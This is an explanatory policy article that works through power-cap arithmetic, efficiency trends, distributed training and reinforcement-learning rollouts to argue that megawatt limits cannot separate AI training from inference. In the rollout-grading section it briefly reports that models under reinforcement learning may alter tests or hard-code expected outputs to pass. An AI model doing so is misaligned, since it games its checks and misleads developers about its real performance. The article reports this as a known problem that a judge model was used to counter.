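# Why power caps cannot separate frontier training from AI inference

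## What a power cap limits and what it is meant to prevent

A power cap is a legal or treaty limit on the electrical power, in megawatts (MW), that AI data centers may draw. Suppose a cap limits a data center to 100 MW. On Monday its chips answer questions from the public, and on Tuesday the operator uses the same chips to train a new model. The site draws 100 MW on both days, so the operator has complied with the cap and an inspector reading the meter would record the same figure twice, even if the cap was meant to slow down work like Tuesday's training.

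The site is modest by current standards. Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026), an article that argues for strict limits on AI, reports that the largest data center of 2010, a single building in downtown Chicago, could draw 100 MW, while some sites now running can draw 2,000 MW. The Chinese company DeepSeek has already made a switch similar to the one from Monday to Tuesday. In a text from early 2025, which the cloud provider Atlas Cloud carries on its site, DeepSeek said it used all its machines to serve users by day and moved some of them to research and training at night, when fewer people wrote in.

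### Training, inference and reinforcement learning

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, together with a procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. Training is the computation that sets the parameters. Developers pass huge amounts of text through the model and adjust the parameters a little at a time so that its predictions improve. A training run is one such computation, and it produces a new or better model.

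Inference means running a model whose parameters stay fixed, for instance to answer a question. A single answer takes almost no computing or energy compared with a training run, but the total grows as more people use the model. *Build AI in America* (2025), a policy paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, noted that many observers expected inference to take at least as much computing and energy as training.

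Reinforcement learning is part of training but involves a good deal of inference. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rates each attempt (called a rollout), and the developers then adjust the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) places this stage last, after a first pass over 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text) and a round of training on worked examples.

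An AI chip can do any of these jobs, since they all consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, according to *How DeepSeek Did It*. It also serves its users on H800s, and does most of the multiplication in the same 8-bit number format it used in training.

### From megawatts to operations

Power is the rate at which energy is used. One megawatt (MW) is a million joules per second, and a site that draws 100 MW around the clock uses 2,400 megawatt-hours (MWh) of energy a day. National and global statistics usually give total energy use. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that the world's data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, which is an average draw of roughly 47,000 MW.

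Computing has the same pair of quantities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) distinguishes the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which is an amount of work, from the number per second, which is a speed. A training-compute threshold concerns the amount, since it applies once a training run exceeds a stated number of FLOP. For a time, for example, a 2023 US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A power cap concerns the speed. It delays training but puts no particular training run out of reach, because an operator who may compute only half as fast can compute for twice as long.

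Some of the power that enters a site goes to cooling and to losses in the building's electrical equipment. The rest is the IT power, which the computing equipment draws. Power usage effectiveness is the energy used by the whole facility divided by the energy used by the IT equipment. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, calculate that at a ratio of 1.1 to 1.2, cooling and electrical losses take between 9 and 17 percent of the total. Of the 100 MW in the example, 83 to 91 MW would then reach the computers. A legislator has to choose whether to cap the power of the whole facility or only the IT power. If the law caps the whole facility, an operator who improves the cooling gets more computing for the same megawatts.

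The IT power then runs chips, something like 100,000 of the Nvidia H100 type in a 100 MW facility, and the chips perform operations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write this last link as an equation:

P = r × F + P₀

Here P is the power, F is the number of operations per second, and r is the energy per operation, in joules. P₀ is the power the machines draw for everything other than arithmetic, such as idling and cooling. A cap on P limits F, provided that r cannot fall below some minimum. The limit on F depends on r, which varies with the number format, the values in the calculation and the chip's voltage. Because r also falls with each better generation of chips, a cap that stays at 100 MW allows more computing every few years. No term represents the purpose of the operations, so training and inference enter the equation in the same way,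 through F and r, and a power cap cannot separate them.

### Why limit computing, and why through electricity

The people who propose such limits worry about what the next models could do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) names two dangers in particular, AI systems that make weapons of mass destruction easier to build and systems that escape human control. Governments could test each finished model instead, but Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer a limit on computing as the first trigger because tests cannot cover every risk that an advanced system might pose. They concede that computing is an indirect proxy, but it has some basis, since according to Anthropic the capabilities of models grow predictably with the computing and energy used to train them.

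*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes two aims of a limit on computing. The limit can keep developers from building dangerous systems directly, by denying them the necessary computing. It can also slow the research that would one day let someone build such a system with less computing than the limit allows. The paper estimates how many innovations in a catalog of past algorithmic advances developers could have produced under a given cap, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow this kind of progress dramatically. It projects that in 2028 the median innovation would need hardware on the order of 1,000 H100 chips, about a hundredth of the example site. A power cap that takes effect at 100 MW would hardly affect such research, so the case for it has to rest on keeping developers from building dangerous systems directly.

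A government may refuse to restrain its own developers if it cannot check that rival states are restraining theirs, so a limit between states needs verification. Counting operations directly is difficult because the counters sit on chips that the operator controls, and Kimpson and colleagues point out that the tamper-resistant equipment for reading them does not yet exist. A power meter on the feed cable avoids this problem because its readings reach the inspector without passing through the operator's chips or software. Baker and colleagues include such sensors among six possible layers of verification and note as an advantage that inspectors could add them to existing data centers, but warn that technical problems remain unsolved.

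Large electrical loads are also hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip at its peak 8-bit speed). The cooling plant makes such a site recognizable. A 10 MW facility fits on about 2,000 square meters and needs an array of cooling towers, while only 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have even one. The 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis, in which an image classifier found every site above that size and missed the only four below it. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to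 conceal.

A power cap also has a practical appeal. The capacity of the grid connection often fixes a data center's size before anyone installs hardware, as *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) observes, so the operator, the utility and the permitting authority already have a number in megawatts to negotiate over.

*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on the blog Continuations, proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of additional data centers each may build. Korolov (2026) reports in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* that numerous local and national authorities already have moratoria on data center construction in force. In the US Senate, Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in March. These measures limit construction rather than the power existing sites may draw,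 but like a power cap, they don't distinguish between uses. Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a member of the House of Representatives, announced the legislation as a pause in AI development for the safety of humanity. Its text covers any site for the "development or operation" of AI models at scale, and any site above 20 MW with very dense server racks or liquid cooling, whatever the machines are doing.

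### Level, total and pattern

Debates about monitoring AI through its electricity often run together three different measurements.

| Measurement | What it records | At the 100 MW site |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Power at a given time, in MW | 100 MW on Monday and on Tuesday |
| Total | Energy over a period, in MWh | 2,400 MWh on each day |
| Pattern | The rise and fall of power, second by second or faster | Possibly different on the two days |

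A power cap limits only the level of power a site draws, not its total energy use or how much its draw fluctuates. A site that draws 120 MW for half the day and 80 MW for the other half uses 2,400 MWh, the same as a site that draws a steady 100 MW, yet it breaks a 100 MW cap for twelve hours. A site whose draw swings every second can show a flat line on a meter that records hourly averages.

The level of power use cannot separate training from inference, because both can fill a large site. Mughees and colleagues describe their absolute power requirements as comparable. Total energy use might indicate how much computing took place, since every operation uses energy, and an inspector could compare it with the workload the operator reports. The pattern of power use over time might indicate the kind of work, because thousands of chips in a training run pause together to exchange results, whereas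 the load from inference varies with user demand. Both methods are physically plausible, but measurements are needed to establish whether they work against an operator who wants to mislead the inspector. Either would also require instruments and access rights that a power cap alone does not include.

The pattern of power use can matter, depending on how the cap is drafted. Synchronized training produces short spikes well above the average draw, so builders size a site for its peaks. If the law counts hourly averages, brief spikes above 100 MW are allowed as long as the average stays within the limit. If the law forbids any draw above 100 MW, however brief, a training run must keep its average somewhat lower, unless the operator can afford batteries to smooth the load or does so with software. Without such smoothing, a strict limit on peaks would restrict training a little more than a steadier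 load.

A power cap applies however the power is used, which raises the question of whether it can achieve its purpose and whom it would harm. One objection is that a cap tight enough to slow dangerous training also takes computing away from people who only want to use finished models. Baker and colleagues make a similar complaint about US export controls on AI chips, which affect benign uses along with the military ones they target.

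One can also argue that a power cap's bluntness is a strength, because an operator gains nothing by relabeling a training run as inference when the same limit applies to both. The post on Continuations similarly defends its gigawatt limit as "coarse but verifiable".

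## How much training fits under a given number of megawatts

A power cap would work best if it stopped a dangerous training run and left ordinary use alone. Whether any number of megawatts can do both depends on how much computing a megawatt buys:

C = P × e × u × t

A site with P watts of IT power performs C = P × e × u × t operations in t seconds, where e is the peak number of operations per second the hardware delivers per watt and u is the utilization. This formula restates the equation of Kimpson and colleagues as a total over time, with their separate term for idle power included in e. If the site does other work at the same time, the training run gets only a share s of the power, and s × P × e × u × t operations go into it.

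A cap limits only P. The operator still decides how long a run lasts and how many chips to move to it from other work. Newer chips raise e, and better software raises u.

### A worked example at 100 MW

The value of e is hard to estimate from outside because companies run several generations of chips and rarely publish the mix. It is easiest to estimate for OpenAI, which has disclosed its computing capacity in gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts) for three year-ends in a row. The research group Epoch AI, in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), starts from the 1.9 GW that OpenAI reported for the end of 2025, which it takes to be IT power, and infers which chips OpenAI uses from Nvidia's sales. Its median estimate is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or about 916 per megawatt. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's spending on cloud computing is 1.64 million.

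One H100 peaks at 1.979 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. At 916 H100s per megawatt, e is 1.81 × 10^12 operations per second per watt, so a site with 100 MW of IT power peaks at 1.81 × 10^20 operations per second.

No training run reaches that speed, because chips wait for memory and for one another, and hardware fails. Google lost about 7 percent of its training progress on Gemini 2.5 to failures and other interruptions alone, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026). For a much larger run, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* assumes a utilization of 30 percent. At that utilization, the 100 MW site performs 5.4 × 10^19 useful operations per second.

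One proposed treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations. The site passes that limit in about 5 hours. Ostrovsky (2026) estimates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that recent frontier models take around 10^26 operations, which the site completes in about 21 days.

| Size of run (8-bit operations) | Time at 100 MW | Cap that keeps a full year's total below it |
|---|---|---|
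| 10^24 | 5.1 hours | 58 kW |
| 10^25 | 2.1 days | 580 kW |
| 10^26 | 21 days | 5.8 MW |
| 10^27 | 213 days | 58 MW |

The right-hand column gives the power at which a site that did nothing but train for 365 days would just reach the threshold. For 10^24 operations that is 58 kW, enough for about 53 H100-equivalents. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe a 150 MW Meta data center that holds some 83,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, where engineers budget 49 kW for each rack of 36. A cap that reliably kept an operator below 10^24 would therefore leave enough power for roughly one such rack.

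All of these figures count 8-bit operations. These chips do 16-bit arithmetic at about half the speed, so a 16-bit run would need around 10 hours to reach 10^24 operations and 43 days to reach 10^26. The caps in the right-hand column would also double. DeepSeek has already trained a large model mostly in 8 bits, so it is safer for a regulator to plan with the 8-bit figures.

Other uncertainties are of similar size. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for OpenAI's fleet is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, which puts the time to reach 10^26 FLOP between 17 and 30 days. If the cap covers the whole facility rather than only its IT equipment, the 21 days become 26 to 32, because Epoch AI estimates that facility power is 20 to 50 percent above IT power at the large sites it tracks.

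Research requires a larger correction because developers try out many ideas before the final run. Ostrovsky shows that final runs took less than a quarter of research and development computing at each of three companies. With the experiments included, a 10^26 model would occupy the site for at least three months, and perhaps much longer.

### What the same megawatts do for users

OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about evenly between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Suppose a government capped OpenAI at 950 MW, half of 1.9 GW, to leave that service intact. If the company used all of it for training, it would pass 10^24 operations in about half an hour and 10^26 in a little over two days.

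Suppose the government cared more about stopping the run. To keep OpenAI from reaching 10^26 operations within a year, it would have to cap the company at the 5.8 MW from the table, cutting more than 99 percent of the power that served users. To keep it from reaching 10^24, the cap would have to be 58 kW. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot takes about 0.6 watt-hours, so 58 kW covers about 2.3 million messages a day. ChatGPT has roughly a billion weekly users, who could each send one message about every fourteen months.

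A power cap low enough to prevent a training run of 10^26 operations would also prevent almost all of today's inference, because the run ends while inference continues. Over a year, 950 MW could perform about 1.6 × 10^28 training operations at 30 percent utilization, and the run would use 0.6 percent of that. Even if experiments multiplied the compute needed for the model by ten, a cap would still have to remove 94 percent of the power to prevent it.

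The operator can also train without switching off its service. A run of 10^26 takes 22 days on a tenth of the 950 MW. Large sites already divide their machines in this way. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists three users of that data center in Memphis: its owner SpaceXAI, Anthropic, and the coding company Cursor. The data center is the largest known AI site, with 1,246 MW of IT power and 1.475 million H100-equivalents. A tenth of it could complete a 10^26 run in about two weeks.

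The argument depends on the size of the run. A run of 5 × 10^28 operations would take about three years on 950 MW, even with no power left for users. A cap at today's inference level would therefore hold back runs hundreds of times larger than the recent frontier, though because of their size and not because they are training. If the dangerous models need that much computing, the cap is much more useful than the first two rows of the table suggest, but if 10^26 operations are enough, no cap that users would tolerate would offer protection.

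### A national cap

A government could also cap the total for the whole country. In 2025 Anthropic projected that a single frontier training run would use a 5 GW data center in 2028, and that the US AI sector would need at least 50 GW by then, including 20 to 25 GW for frontier training at a handful of companies.

Suppose Congress capped the country's AI power at 25 GW to stop frontier training while preserving other uses. The cap would not make companies give up training first, and 25 GW is enough for five runs of 5 GW each. Congress would have to cut the country's AI power by 90 percent to bring the cap down to the size of one such run. Even then, a company could do the training of a 100-day, 5 GW run in a year using 1.4 GW, less than 3 percent of the projected national total.

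Anthropic's 5 GW now looks high for a single site. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin as the largest planned data center, with a projected 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028. A run that fills Fairwater would need under 5 percent of the 50 GW, which makes the national cap even less able to separate training from inference. Developers might instead reach 5 GW by linking several sites.

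### Capping each site separately

Linked sites matter because a cap of, say, 50 MW per site, with no national total, might seem to hamper training while leaving most inference alone. Anthropic notes that developers train the largest models mainly within single data centers, where huge numbers of chips can exchange results quickly, while inference runs well on a network of smaller sites close to users.

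Epoch AI's study of decentralized training works through a 10 GW training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site is next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare, and a 4,800 km fiber network connects them. Every site holds a copy of the model and processes its part of each batch of training data. The sites then exchange their computed adjustments, combine them, and update their copies before the next batch.

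The hardware would have a peak speed of 2 × 10^22 operations per second. At 30 percent utilization, it would perform about 5 × 10^28 operations in 100 days, a hundred times as many as were used to train Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The distance between the sites matters little. A batch takes 4.8 seconds to process, and exchanging the adjustments takes about 0.22 seconds, only 0.024 of which is signal travel time. At worst, the run would take five days longer than at a single site. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

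Nobody has trained at this scale across so many sites, but companies have linked sites on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several data centers, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer large campuses where they can get the power, because linked sites have more points of failure and need more permits, but a per-site cap would remove that option.

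A low enough power cap would also have some effect by itself. In the calculation, each site needs a connection of 6 petabits per second to each of its two neighbors, or 12 in total. A 300 MW site has enough network ports for about 44 petabits per second, so a 100 MW site would have enough for about 15, only slightly more than it needs. Below about that size, sites could not keep up with the traffic.

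An operator could get around this by accepting a slower run. With a tenth of the bandwidth, each exchange would take about 2 seconds, and the run would last roughly 140 days instead of 105. Training a model with fewer parameters would require exchanging less data. A per-site cap therefore burdens training more than inference, but only by adding some difficult engineering and a few extra weeks.

A worldwide limit on total AI data center capacity would not exclude the run either, unless it were set far below present levels. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of all AI data centers at about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025, three times what the 23 sites would need.

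### Rising efficiency under a fixed cap

OpenAI had 916 H100-equivalents per megawatt at the end of 2025, 43 percent more than the 643 or so it had a year earlier. At the end of 2023 it had about 515, although that figure is rough because OpenAI rounded its power to 0.2 GW.

Other measurements give a similar rate. Epoch AI reports in its overview of energy use that the efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40 percent a year. It also found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten months, which implies about 43 percent more computing per megawatt each year. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits a trend to Nvidia's data-center chips and finds that the energy for a 16-bit operation falls by about 31 percent a year, so the number of operations per joule rises by 45 percent.

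Shorter number formats make energy efficiency improve faster. When Zheng and colleagues count each chip at the lowest precision it supports, energy per operation falls by 42 percent a year, which means 72 percent more operations per joule. Jouppi and colleagues report that the peak performance per watt of Google's chips rose about 30-fold between 2017 and 2025, or 53 percent a year. But the latest generation gets half of its speed from 8-bit arithmetic, which the first did not have. In 16-bit terms, the gain is about 15-fold, or 40 percent a year.

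At 40 percent a year, a cap that stays at 100 MW loosens quickly.

| Years after the cap takes effect | Computing speed at 100 MW | Time to 10^26 operations | Cap that would hold speed constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 21 days | 100 MW |
| 1 | 1.4 times | 15 days | 71 MW |
| 3 | 2.7 times | 8 days | 36 MW |
| 5 | 5.4 times | 4 days | 19 MW |

To hold computing speed constant, a government would have to lower the cap by about 29 percent every year. It would also have to guess that rate in advance, which is difficult because progress is uneven. The performance per watt of Google's training chips rose only 6 percent between the 2021 and 2023 generations, then more than fivefold by 2025.

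These gains reach a site only when the operator replaces its chips, and a cap gives it a reason to do so sooner. In Epoch AI's figures, an H100 uses 1,453 W of IT power, including its share of the server and network. A GB200 uses 2,090 W but counts as 2.53 H100s. A 100 MW site could run about 69,000 H100s. Replacing them with GB200s would give it the equivalent of 121,000, a gain of 76 percent with the same power.

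An operator can also get more computation from a fixed power supply by running its chips below their rated power. Meta had to do this at its 150 MW site because the electricity supply was fixed, even though there was no legal cap. Nvidia allows a GB200 to draw up to 1,200 W, but the last few hundred watts add little speed. In simulations by Ardestani and colleagues, lowering the limit to 1,000 W cut the chip's power by 17 percent and its performance by 5 percent, partly because memory speed stays the same over that range.

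The engineers planned to limit each chip to 960 W. This made each chip a little slower, but the site had room for about 86,000 chips instead of 74,000, so the cluster could train about 11 percent faster. They installed around 83,000 because of other constraints, such as the number of ports on the network switches. Once the chips were running, the engineers measured some spare power and raised the limit to 1,020 W, which sped up training by another 2 to 3 percent. At 30 percent utilization, the cluster would pass 10^26 operations in nine or ten days.

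Differences in efficiency also complicate a treaty. The Chinese data center in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW, or about 476 per megawatt. Colossus 2, with recent Nvidia chips, has about 1,184. If the United States and China agreed on equal caps in megawatts, the American sites could compute up to two and a half times as fast, and China would have grounds to ask for more power. Any extra power granted for its less efficient chips would become too generous as those chips improved.

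A fixed power cap that binds would slow the growth of training runs considerably. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, through more chips, longer runs and better processors. Under the cap, growth could come only from better processors, which contribute a factor of about 1.4 a year, and from training for longer or taking chips from other work. A hundredfold increase, which takes about three years at the fivefold pace, would take nearly fourteen from better processors alone.

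## Inference that makes models more capable, in training and in use

A power cap limits inference along with training, but a government worried about dangerous models might want to limit some of that inference anyway. The reasons to do so have become stronger since late 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Developers now run inference on a very large scale to train models, and a finished model can often solve harder problems if it uses more inference on each one.

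### One step of reinforcement learning

To make a model better at programming, a developer might begin one step of reinforcement learning with a batch of 100 programming tasks. The current version of the model attempts each task 16 times, the usual number in the production runs that *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes. These 1,600 attempts are called rollouts, and producing them is inference. On a long task, the model may go through dozens of rounds of writing some reasoning, running a command on an isolated computer and reading the result before it submits an answer.

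A grader then scores each rollout. For programming, the grader can be a set of tests that runs on ordinary processors. But tests are easy to fool. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the company Reflection, notes that a model may alter the tests or write the expected outputs into its program. Reflection therefore used inference for grading as well, running a second model as a judge that reviewed rollouts that had passed and could overturn the result.

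Next comes the update, the only stage that changes the parameters. A survey by Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, gives the formula by which one common method decides how much each rollout should count:

A = (r − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here r is the rollout's score, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for the same task, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If 4 of the 16 attempts pass and score 1 while the rest score 0, each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The chips that do the update (the trainer) process the rollouts again and adjust the parameters to make the text of the successes more likely and the text of the failures less likely. If all 16 attempts pass, or all fail, every weight is zero, and the model learns nothing from the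 computing used on them.

Finally the trainer sends the new parameters to the chips that generate rollouts, and the next step begins.

| Stage | What happens | Inference? |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | The current model attempts each task several times | Yes |
| Grading | Tests or a judge model score the attempts | Yes, if a model does the grading |
| Update | The trainer adjusts the parameters | No |
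| Transfer | The new parameters go to the generating chips | No |

Large systems generate rollouts and train on them at the same time. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) describe in *INTELLECT-3* how they did this for a model with 106 billion parameters, using up to 512 Nvidia H200 chips. A small coordinating program collects finished rollouts and sends them to the trainer in batches. It also sends each new set of parameters from the trainer to the generating chips as soon as it is ready. Those chips pause, load the new parameters and continue their half-finished rollouts, so different versions of the model may write the beginning and end of the same answer.

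The overlap saves a lot of waiting because rollouts vary widely in length. Beam's median rollout took about 12 minutes, but roughly 2 percent took more than an hour. About one in five updates included at least one rollout that had run for more than six hours. On average, the text that Reflection trained on came from a model five versions behind the one in the trainer.

### Rollouts on other chips and at other sites

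Developers schedule inference and training in different ways. At DeepSeek, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the same chips alternate between generating rollouts and updating the model. Once they have enough rollouts, the update interrupts any still in progress. *CTRL* (2026), a research system, runs rollouts and updates on every chip at once, so an inspector who could see exactly what one chip was doing would find both inference and training. On four H100s, running both together kept the hardware active 96 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent when two chips generated rollouts and two ran updates.

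Other developers use separate chips for rollouts and updates. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) used 256 H200 chips for each to train a model with 397 billion parameters that operates computers through their screens. A full run of 1,000 updates took about five days.

When rollouts and training run on separate chips, those chips don't have to be in the same building. Rollouts need far less bandwidth than the exchange of updates among Epoch AI's 23 linked sites, because the generating chips send back mostly text, and each update changes the parameters so little that the trainer can send just the differences.

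Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how this works with a model of about a trillion parameters. After every update, the trainer uploaded a compressed file of a few gigabytes to ordinary cloud storage. Clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded it and rebuilt the new model, without any direct connection to the training cluster. Another company, Fireworks AI, ran this inference for Cursor. An inspector at one of those clusters would have correctly found an inference provider serving a customer, although the customer was using the inference to train a model.

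*AuroraRL* (2026) similarly spreads rollouts over several cloud providers and regions, and can use older or weaker chips such as Nvidia's A100 and L40. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), scattered machines query a central server to find which step still lacks rollouts, then generate some for it. A power cap on each site would therefore hinder rollouts even less than it would hinder pretraining, the first long pass over text.

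Rollouts can also share chips with paying customers. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a single inference fleet that handles customer traffic, internal tests and rollouts, while the trainer has its own chips. In *ROSE* (2026), Gao, Zhao and colleagues run rollouts and customer traffic on the same chip at the same time. They replayed a day of real user traffic on eight Nvidia H800s and found that serving it used only 19 percent of the chips' computing capacity on average, since operators install enough hardware for the busiest moments. ROSE uses the spare capacity for rollouts and frees it when user traffic rises. It works even if the serving chips are in a different data center from the trainer, and it raised training throughput by 1.3 to 3.3 times over systems with a fixed set of chips, while users' response times stayed within their targets.

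Rollouts differ from ordinary service in some respects. Gholipour and colleagues point out that the generating chips must also return the probability of each token, in close agreement with the trainer's own calculation, and that the slowest answers matter more than the average ones. An inspector with access to the software could look for such signs, and for the regular arrival of new parameters, but this does not establish that a power meter could detect any of them. The generating software itself does little to distinguish rollouts from ordinary service, because Senghaas and colleagues used standard servers of the kind that answer users and added only a few functions, such as one for loading new parameters.

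### How much of training is inference

Several groups have measured how much of reinforcement learning consists of rollouts. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a project to train Cantonese reasoning models, also reports results for two small models.

| Source | Parameters | Setup | Share taken by rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 32 billion | Stages in turn, answers of up to 16,000 tokens | 91% of time for math, 84% for code |
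| Gao and colleagues | 8 and 32 billion | Stages in turn on 16 H800s | Over 70% of time |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | 8 billion | Median step of 462 seconds | 81% of time |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | 30 billion | Median step of 889 seconds | 87% of time |
| *Qwen-CUA* | 397 billion | Separate chips, 512 H200s | 50% of chips |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 501 billion | Separate chips, about 10,500 GB300s | 80–84% of chips |

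Some of these figures are probably high. He and colleagues and Gao and colleagues were presenting ways to speed up rollouts, and they measured systems in which every chip waits for the longest answer. He and colleagues estimate that over 46 percent of the computing resources in such systems sit idle, so part of their 84 to 91 percent is waiting. The rollout share also depends on the length of the answers. It rose above 95 percent when He and colleagues allowed 32,000 tokens or more, whereas Gholipour and colleagues measured only 49 percent with short, production-style answers and 58 percent with longer ones.

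Beam is the best case to use because it is large and recent, and its developers had already removed most of the waiting. They ran between 3.9 and 5.4 generating chips for every trainer chip, so generation used 80 to 84 percent of the chips. The campaign lasted about four weeks and produced more than 100 million rollouts.

Less is known about how much of a model's whole training goes to reinforcement learning. Reflection used 6,144 chips for 21.9 days to pretrain Beam, or about 135,000 chip-days. Reinforcement learning took about 294,000 chip-days, or 69 percent of the total for the two stages, which leaves out some shorter stages. Inference therefore took between 55 and 58 percent of the chip time in these two stages. For Grok 4, xAI reportedly used about as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. In the Cantonese project, reinforcement learning took 1,697 chip-hours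 and the other stages took 327, but the developers started from models that someone else had pretrained. Few of the largest companies publish such figures, so it is hard to say how typical Beam is.

If a law limits training but counts only the updates, it misses the fraction r of a run that rollouts take, and a developer who stays within a limit L can use L / (1 − r) in total. For Beam's reinforcement learning, r is 0.80 to 0.84, measured in chip time. The law would count between 46,000 and 60,000 of the 294,000 chip-days, and a developer at the limit could run a campaign five or six times as large as the legislators intended.

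The gap is smaller if the law counts operations, as most proposed thresholds do. Reflection estimates that training on one token takes about six operations for each parameter in use. Generating a token takes about two, since the chips don't have to compute adjustments to the parameters. If the trainer uses every generated token once, rollouts account for two of every eight operations, so r is only 0.25. Rollouts take up a much larger share of chip time because a model generates its answer one token after another. The chip has to fetch large amounts of data from memory for each token, which leaves much of its arithmetic capacity idle.

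Developers also throw many rollouts away, for instance when all attempts at a task get the same score. Gao and colleagues saw one step in which the system generated 5.7 times as many rollouts as the batch required. At that rate, generation would take 11.4 operations per parameter for every six in the update, and r would be 0.66. One proposed treaty limits training after pretraining to 10^23 operations. If it counted only updates, a developer could perform 1.3 × 10^23 operations in total if every rollout were used, and 2.9 × 10^23 if it generated 5.7 times as many rollouts as it used.

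Chip time is the better guide for a power cap, because a chip draws power even while it waits for memory, though perhaps less than at full speed. Epoch AI assigns 2,090 W to each GB200, the predecessor of Beam's chips. At that rate, the whole campaign would have needed about 22 MW, of which the trainer accounted for only 3 to 5 MW. A government that exempted inference from its cap would therefore exempt around four-fifths of the power for this part of Beam's training.

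Because the trainer is small, a developer with a pretrained model could in principle compute the updates at a site below the roughly 10 MW that satellites can reliably detect, and buy the rollouts from inference providers. The newer chips draw somewhat more power than the GB200, but not enough to change this.

### Training on a model's own answers

Reinforcement learning turns inference into training within hours or days. Inference can also feed into training more slowly, through data. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Toby Ord (2025) distinguishes between inference during training, which produces something for a model to learn from, and inference at deployment, which serves a request. He expects companies to use both, but treats them separately because their consequences for regulation differ.

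The simplest use of inference in training is to generate synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for another model to learn from. Mathematics and programming suit this well because a computer can check the results. A developer can have a reasoning model write many proofs and programs, keep the best of those that pass the checks, and add them to the text for the next pretraining run. A developer can also use inference to improve human-written training data, by having a model rate each document and discarding the poor ones.

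Reflection did something similar with Beam. Before reinforcement learning began, an earlier version of the model attempted a selection of the tasks. The developers filtered the attempts for correctness and quality, then trained the new version on those that passed. Later they trained two specialized models, one for long tasks and one for safe and helpful behavior, and merged them through distillation. The merged model generated answers, the specialists calculated the probabilities they would have given each token, and the developers trained the merged model to match those probabilities more closely. Both procedures involve inference whose only purpose is to train a model.

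Ord is more concerned about a loop that repeats these steps, called iterated distillation and amplification. Developers first amplify a model by letting it use far more inference than usual, which improves its answers. They then train a successor to give answers of that quality without the extra inference, amplify the successor, and so on.

AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned in this way. It started from a network with random parameters that suggested moves and estimated who was winning. Before each move, a search procedure ran the network thousands of times, which made the program play better than the network could alone. After the program had played 25,000 games against itself, the developers trained the network to predict the search's preferred moves and the results of the games. They then repeated the process with the improved network.

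In 40 days the program played 29 million games, which Ord estimates is about 1,160 rounds. Its final rating with search was 5,185, while the best human players are in the low 3,000s. Without search, the network rated 3,055, the level of a professional. It had started with no knowledge of Go and reached that level by learning from the results of its own inference.

Ord does not know whether the loop would work as well for language models. The gains might stop after a few rounds, or each round might require a larger model, and he notes that no laboratory had visibly succeeded with it by October 2025. A step of reinforcement learning already does something similar on a small scale. The best of 16 attempts is usually better than a typical one, and the update makes attempts like the best one more common.

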